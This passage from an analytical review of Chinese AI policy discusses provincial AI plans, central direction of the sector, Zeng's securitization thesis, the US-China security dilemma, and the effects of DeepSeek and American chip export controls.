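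But Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) put the city's AI industry above 550 billion yuan. That is nearly half of the ministry's national total, but the two figures are probably not comparable, since Shanghai's covers the AI industry in general and not only its core. Some of the national growth since 2019 may also reflect a wider definition. The real growth must still be large, but it is an imperfect test of the plan because some of it comes from generative AI, which produces text and images. Singer and Sheehan write that the potential of generative AI was not yet apparent to Chinese policymakers in the years after 2017.

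### What the provinces wanted from AI

Khanal and colleagues examined the motives of local governments more systematically than Zeng had. They gathered 580 provincial AI policy documents from 2017 to 2022 and compared the main provincial plans with the State Council's national plan. The national plan referred to international or technological competition 14 times, national security eight times and defence 11 times. All the provincial plans together referred to competition 11 times, national security four times and defence 14 times. Several governments, including those of Beijing, Shanghai and Jiangsu, used none of these terms. Most of the references to defence came from provinces, such as Shaanxi, that had large military industries and hoped to sell AI to them. Anhui gave competition with other Chinese provinces as a reason for its plan.

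This is good evidence for Zeng's view that local governments care mainly about growth, but weaker evidence that they ignore national strategy. A province has no army or foreign policy, so it would have little reason to discuss either in an industrial plan. A more telling difference is that the State Council wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, where it admitted that China was behind, while the provinces wrote mostly about applications and companies. A local leader who needs results within a few years has little to gain from basic research.

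Khanal and colleagues also examined why some provinces responded faster than others. They scored each province on its companies, universities, income and political weight, then looked for combinations of these that went with a quick response. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which suits samples too small for ordinary statistics. They concluded that provinces with strong companies and political weight but weaker universities were quick to issue a plan, and suspected that some copied the central text to show loyalty. Their data give limited support to the conclusion about speed, since two of their four example provinces, Guangdong and Anhui, came 13th and 18th out of the 24 that had issued a plan.

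Local governments varied widely in how soon they followed the national plan with long-term plans of their own. Two provinces did so within three months, while the city of Beijing, the country's leading centre for AI, took until May 2023. Seven provinces still had no long-term plan by then. Beijing had not been idle, since it had set targets for 2020. It seems to have had less need than poorer places to show its obedience.

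### More direction from the centre

Creemers noticed in his review that digital policy was becoming more centralised, and wondered how long Zeng's argument would hold. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that this centralisation has now happened. In his view, Beijing could leave AI to local governments and companies as long as these could buy what they needed abroad. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips, local subsidies could not make up for the loss, and from 2022 the central government took closer control of chips, computing and AI. It left more freedom in sectors where growth was the main concern, a combination Bartley calls a hybrid.

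His explanation is plausible, but much of his evidence consists of official calls for "overall coordination", and one of the two documents he quotes dates from 2021, before the change he describes. Central control has also had mixed results. Beijing wanted China to make 70 per cent of its own semiconductors by 2025, but the estimates Bartley cites put the share at 30 per cent in 2024.

At a April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the party's second-highest decision-making body, Xi Jinping called for China to apply its "new national system" to AI, which means concentrating ministries, companies and researchers on a strategic goal. He singled out high-end chips and basic software, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Johnson (2025) reports in *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* that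 the industry ministry met in June to put Xi's instructions into practice. Johnson expects private firms such as DeepSeek to take on public duties, including sharing data. On paper, companies in major state projects must already contribute intellectual property to national pools. Yet Xi said in the same speech that he wanted companies to lead innovation, so he does not appear to be planning a return to the command economy.

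Money and infrastructure are better evidence of central direction than speeches. An American Affairs essay describes a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan that requires provinces to contribute their own money. In 2022 the planning agency launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which sends computing work from the crowded coast to data centres in provinces with cheap energy, such as Guizhou. The essay is inconsistent about Beijing's role in this. It says in one place that central planning forces western provinces to specialise, and in another that they find their roles without instructions. Both may be partly true, since Guizhou already had cheap hydroelectric power and a mild climate.

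Elsewhere, the competition Zeng described continues. Many cities now issue vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for computing power. These are typically worth between 140,000 and 200,000 dollars, though Hangzhou has offered as much as 1.1 million. American Affairs also describes a local subsidy that serves a national aim, since the city of Beijing refunds 40 per cent of the cost of Chinese-made computing but only 30 per cent for foreign. Zeng wrote in 2020 that geopolitical factors were "largely irrelevant" to the development of Chinese AI. That was already an overstatement, and the fight over chips has made it much harder to defend.

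In July 2025 Xi complained in public that local officials always proposed the same few projects, among them AI and computing power. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) quotes him as asking, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" A month later the State Council launched AI Plus, which set targets for adoption across the economy and gave every province another reason to pursue AI. The new five-year plan, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, mentions AI more than 50 times, nearly five times as often as the previous one.

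Officials in Beijing are still trying to reconcile the two messages. In July 2026, Zhang Kailin of the planning agency said that regions should build on their own strengths and avoid "disorderly competition and blind expansion", according to People's Daily (2026). Zeng's interviewee had also complained of "disorderly" competition over AI six years earlier.

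## 2021: AI as a matter of national security

China's provinces wrote little about national security in their AI plans, but the central government raised it from the start. In the 2017 plan, the State Council called for AI to "elevate national defense strength and assure and protect national security", and made closer links between civilian and military AI one of six main tasks. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) concluded that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise people inside China, and that doing so could damage the industry it wants to build.

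### How an issue becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and colleagues in Copenhagen developed securitization theory in the 1990s to explain why governments treat some dangers as matters of security and leave others to ordinary politics. In their account, a speaker with authority, usually a political leader, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. This is often the state, but it can also be a nation's identity or the natural environment. If an audience accepts the claim, whether or not the threat is real, the speaker can take measures that people would otherwise resist, such as secrecy or emergency powers. Without that acceptance, the speaker has only tried to make the issue a matter of security.

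In Zeng's article, the central government presents AI as a security matter to local states, companies, intellectuals and the general public. He finds three sources for this security language. The first is China's long-standing anxiety about its technological weakness, which he links in the 2022 book to the "century of humiliation", the period before 1949 when stronger foreign powers repeatedly defeated the country. The second is China's growing rivalry with the United States. The third is the leadership's worry about regime security, meaning the safety of the party's rule rather than of the country.

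Regime security is harder to use to win support than the other two. A leader can tell anyone that foreign powers threaten China, but a threat to the party may not worry everyone. Regime security therefore probably explains why the leaders care about AI better than it explains how they persuade others to care.

The theory also fits the early measures badly. After 2017 the government offered subsidies and tax breaks and set ambitious targets, all normal tools of Chinese industrial policy. Singer and Sheehan, in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment study, call the years from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era", when the government invested heavily and regulated very little. Security language in those years seems to have raised AI's priority without being used to justify exceptional measures.

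*Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) dates the "comprehensive securitization" of Chinese science and technology policy from 2012, five years before the 2017 AI plan. If that is right, China's leaders treated AI as a security matter partly because they were coming to see all important technology that way.

### Whether the audiences were persuaded

Zeng writes that security language has been "helpful in convincing domestic actors". This is hard to reconcile with his other 2021 article, which says that the people driving Chinese AI "have little awareness of the bigger geopolitical picture". People who barely notice geopolitics cannot have found a geopolitical threat very persuasive. Perhaps officials and companies repeat the language because it helps them get funds, as they do with policy slogans, but then their repeating it would not show whether they believe in the threat.

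The general public's role is also unclear. In his 2021 interview with Horton, Zeng said that public debates "have not shaped the national agenda on AI" in China. If so, the government did not need the public's agreement to act.

Many people in China seem to see AI as a national struggle. According to openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind*, the Chinese public regards the founders of Huawei and DeepSeek as heroes. American officials did much to persuade people that China faces a threat, so Beijing hardly has to make that argument itself. The first Trump administration put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that selling chips to China would leave its developers "addicted" to American technology, which reminded people in China of the Opium Wars.

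A more general doubt is whether the theory works in a state that controls debate. In a democracy, a parliament or the voters can openly reject a leader's claim, but in China silence may mean agreement, indifference or fear. Eszterhai, who applies the theory to China's grand strategy between 2013 and 2023, partly addresses this problem by considering foreign pressure as well as what Chinese leaders say. Researchers could also judge acceptance by what people do, since even in a one-party state officials can stall, investors can invest elsewhere and engineers can emigrate.

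The response looks strong at first by that test. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* reports that people founded more than 4,350 semiconductor companies in China in the first two months of 2021, when Xi was renewing his call for a home-grown chip industry. But the industry lacked the skilled people and time it needed, and had already had several scandals. As with the fake AI companies, some founders probably wanted the money on offer. Founding a company is better evidence of support than silence is, but it doesn't show whether the founder acted out of patriotism or opportunism.

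### What military writers feared

Zeng's best evidence about any of the four audiences came later and concerns intellectuals. For *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), he collected every article in China's largest academic database whose title contained the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military". He found 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totaling more than 800,000 characters. Most of the writers were officers, engineers and scholars at military institutes, universities and companies. Their articles are public, so they give some insight into military thinking but do not represent the army's official position.

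Of the 140 articles, 90 mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. After a single article in 1988, the writers showed little interest in the subject until 2015. In late 2014 Chuck Hagel, then US defence secretary, announced the "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping America's military lead through new technology. AlphaGo's victory at Go followed in 2016. That year Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University wrote that an army can make up for old machinery by buying new equipment, and for poor information systems given time. He thought AI was different, because "war may not give you time to catch up".

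The writers mostly want China to catch up with the United States, and few discuss overtaking it. They admire American ideas and closely follow American practice. Some think China also lags behind Israel and Russia in using military AI. Zeng contrasts this with the popular view in Washington that China has already won the AI race.

His finding is persuasive for the writers he read, but there are reasons not to take their anxiety entirely at face value. People who write about military AI tend to believe in it, as Zeng acknowledges. He found few sceptics, among them Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that AI might bring the army "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Many of the writers also had something to gain. Zeng opens with a call for China to catch up urgently, written by an employee of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company that would expect to get some of the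 work. He showed in his research on slogans how Chinese organisations use national causes to seek resources, but he does not consider that possibility here.

China's desire to catch up is also weak evidence of what it would do afterwards. The State Council's goal for 2030 already went beyond catching up.

The dates are a problem for the 2021 article too. Hu was warning about AI a year before the State Council published its plan. Military intellectuals were therefore more than an audience for the government's message, and may have helped write it in response to what they saw the Americans doing.

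### The security dilemma

Zeng uses this evidence to describe a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe and respond with more of its own. The Third Offset and AlphaGo alarmed Chinese strategists. Many of them also took two White House reports on AI, published in 2016, as a sign that America was making AI a national strategy. China's State Council issued its own plan the next year, and Zeng cites American analysts who thought it closely resembled the White House reports. The Chinese plan then alarmed Washington. Zeng believes that American fears of a centrally directed Chinese effort helped lead the Biden administration to restrict chip sales.

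Zeng worries most about how the AI arms race affects safety. An army that wants to be first may cut testing short and deploy a weapon before anyone understands how it behaves. If this seems to work, other armies will do the same, and the first army will lose its advantage while the danger grows for everyone.

A security dilemma is easiest to escape when both sides mainly want to be safe, because each can then reassure the other. AI makes reassurance difficult because the same image-recognition software can sort parcels or pick targets, and because the 2017 plan deliberately brought civilian and military developers together. Both governments probably also want more than safety, since both have said openly that they want to lead in AI.

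*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies securitization theory to the United States, using 25 public statements, so Beijing is not alone in treating AI as a security matter. Zeng thinks the United States could use its influence better. He argues that because Chinese strategists copy American practice, careful American rules on military AI might spread to China, including a rule that humans must control nuclear weapons. In November 2024, a few months before his article appeared, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow and had no means of verification, but it shows that some cooperation was still possible despite the rivalry.

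### China's attempt to write the rules

The rivalry has also affected the international rules for AI. *Shaping AI's Future?* (Cheng and Zeng, 2023) attributes China's interest in these rules to a change in its foreign policy. From the late 1970s Deng Xiaoping told the country to keep a low profile and never claim leadership. After the financial crisis of 2008, Chinese scholars argued over whether this advice was out of date, and under Xi the government adopted a more active policy of "striving for achievement". AI looked like a good place to start because most of its rules were still unwritten, while those of the International Monetary Fund are decades old and hard to change.

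China published national AI standards and sent experts to the international bodies that set them. One Chinese proposal, on the design of systems that organise knowledge, won approval. But these bodies had rejected many other Chinese proposals for technical standards at an early stage because the proposals were of poor quality. Cheng and Zeng blame the government's hurry to become a leader, which encouraged quantity over quality.

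Another obstacle was that much of the early work on AI rules took place in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, and in the G7, and China belongs to neither. Many Americans also valued the Global Partnership on AI, a newer body founded on democratic principles, as a tool against China. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) likewise finds that China's international AI policy combines ambition with a fear of isolation.

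China's nationalistic tone, which Zeng called "unhelpful" in the Horton interview, may have worsened this isolation but did not cause most of it. The G7 and the OECD had left China out long before anyone worried about its AI, and the disagreement over how much power a state should have over its citizens would remain even if Beijing softened its tone.

Zeng continued to take China's offers of cooperation seriously. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. A few days later, Zeng wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that China's appeal for global governance was loud and clear, and asked whether the United States was listening.

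In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) suggest that listening may not be enough. They mapped how words such as "safety" and "risk" connect to other words in official AI texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They conclude that the three are regulating different things, though they use much the same vocabulary. EU officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system to improve, and Chinese officials as part of the infrastructure of society and the state.

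Zeng mostly blames geopolitical rivalry for the lack of cooperation, whereas Guo and Zhang argue that rivalry cannot explain it all. Guo and Zhang may go too far in saying that the governments have no shared object to discuss. Word patterns in policy texts cannot establish what negotiators can agree on, and Biden and Xi did not need a common theory of AI to agree about nuclear weapons. Still, Guo and Zhang's result is a reason to expect narrow agreements on particular uses of AI before any general one.

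### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that it worried Beijing because China seemed to be losing ground in an important technology, and because a chatbot that could discuss anything threatened the party's ideology and regime security. Scholars at Huaqiao University in Fujian raised similar points in an article that appears in English as CSIS's *A Reshaped World?*. They expected leadership in AI to shape the balance of power between countries through productivity, technical standards and the control of information.

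The government responded by regulating and investing at the same time. In July 2023 the internet regulator and six other agencies issued rules for generative AI. Services must uphold "core socialist values", and those that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so engineers can experiment freely before release.

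The policy began before ChatGPT, however. Amiel's *The Ideological Infrastructure of Chinese AI* treats the 2023 rules as part of one system with earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis" (text, images and sound generated by software). The regulator had approved the deep synthesis rules just before ChatGPT came out. The party already wanted to control what machines produce, as it controls what people publish, and ChatGPT made this more urgent.

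In January 2025 a Chinese advance alarmed the United States in turn. DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, released a model called R1 that came close to OpenAI's best public model at reasoning, and let anyone download it. Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, lost nearly 600 billion dollars of its market value in a day. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Zeng sees this as the next stage of the security dilemma, in which American insecurity is now intensifying the race.

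The sequence fits, but DeepSeek is an awkward example of the mobilisation he described in 2021. A hedge fund had financed the company, and the science ministry had not chosen it for its "national team" of firms. DeepSeek better supports his other argument, that private companies drive Chinese AI and foreigners mistake their success for the result of a government plan. Washington was still alarmed, which suggests that the security dilemma does not depend much on whether Chinese leaders call AI a security matter.

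### The warning and the chip controls

In 2021 Zeng warned that security language could push China in an "inward-looking, techno-nationalistic direction" that would seriously harm its AI industry and its hopes of leading the field. In the book he added that mutual suspicion was discouraging investors, entrepreneurs and skilled workers from going into Chinese AI.

The Biden administration reacted with large packages of controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. According to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2024), these measures accelerated Beijing's push for home-grown technology. China had already launched a plan for self-reliance in semiconductors in 1986, but the controls gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to look for domestic suppliers, since they could lose their American ones at any time.

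Nvidia's sales in China show how far the country has turned inward. The company designed weaker chips for China, including the H20, to comply with the controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied. By September Beijing was refusing an even weaker chip. Zeng wrote in a column that month that the American reasoning behind such chips was that Washington would keep its lead, Nvidia would keep its profits, and China would remain dependent on American suppliers.

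This episode comes closer to full securitization than anything in the 2017 plan, because the government named a threat and discouraged companies from buying chips that many of them wanted. It also harmed Chinese developers, as Zeng had warned. But once American officials had said they wanted China to depend on American technology, Beijing had a reason besides nationalism to refuse, and even a government with no interest in mobilising anybody might have done the same.

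Zeng was right that China's AI companies would face growing foreign restrictions. It is much less clear that Chinese security language caused them, since American officials were also reacting to China's military modernisation and the quality of its technology.

His prediction of serious harm to the industry has not come true so far. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are now Chinese, and they are only some months behind the strongest American models. Chinese companies might have done even better with unlimited chips. But instead of turning inward, they have become leaders by giving their models away to foreigners.

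Beijing has also shown that it can restrict what Chinese companies share. In August 2020, when the Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added several AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. One was software that recommends content to each user, which ByteDance would then need official permission to sell abroad.
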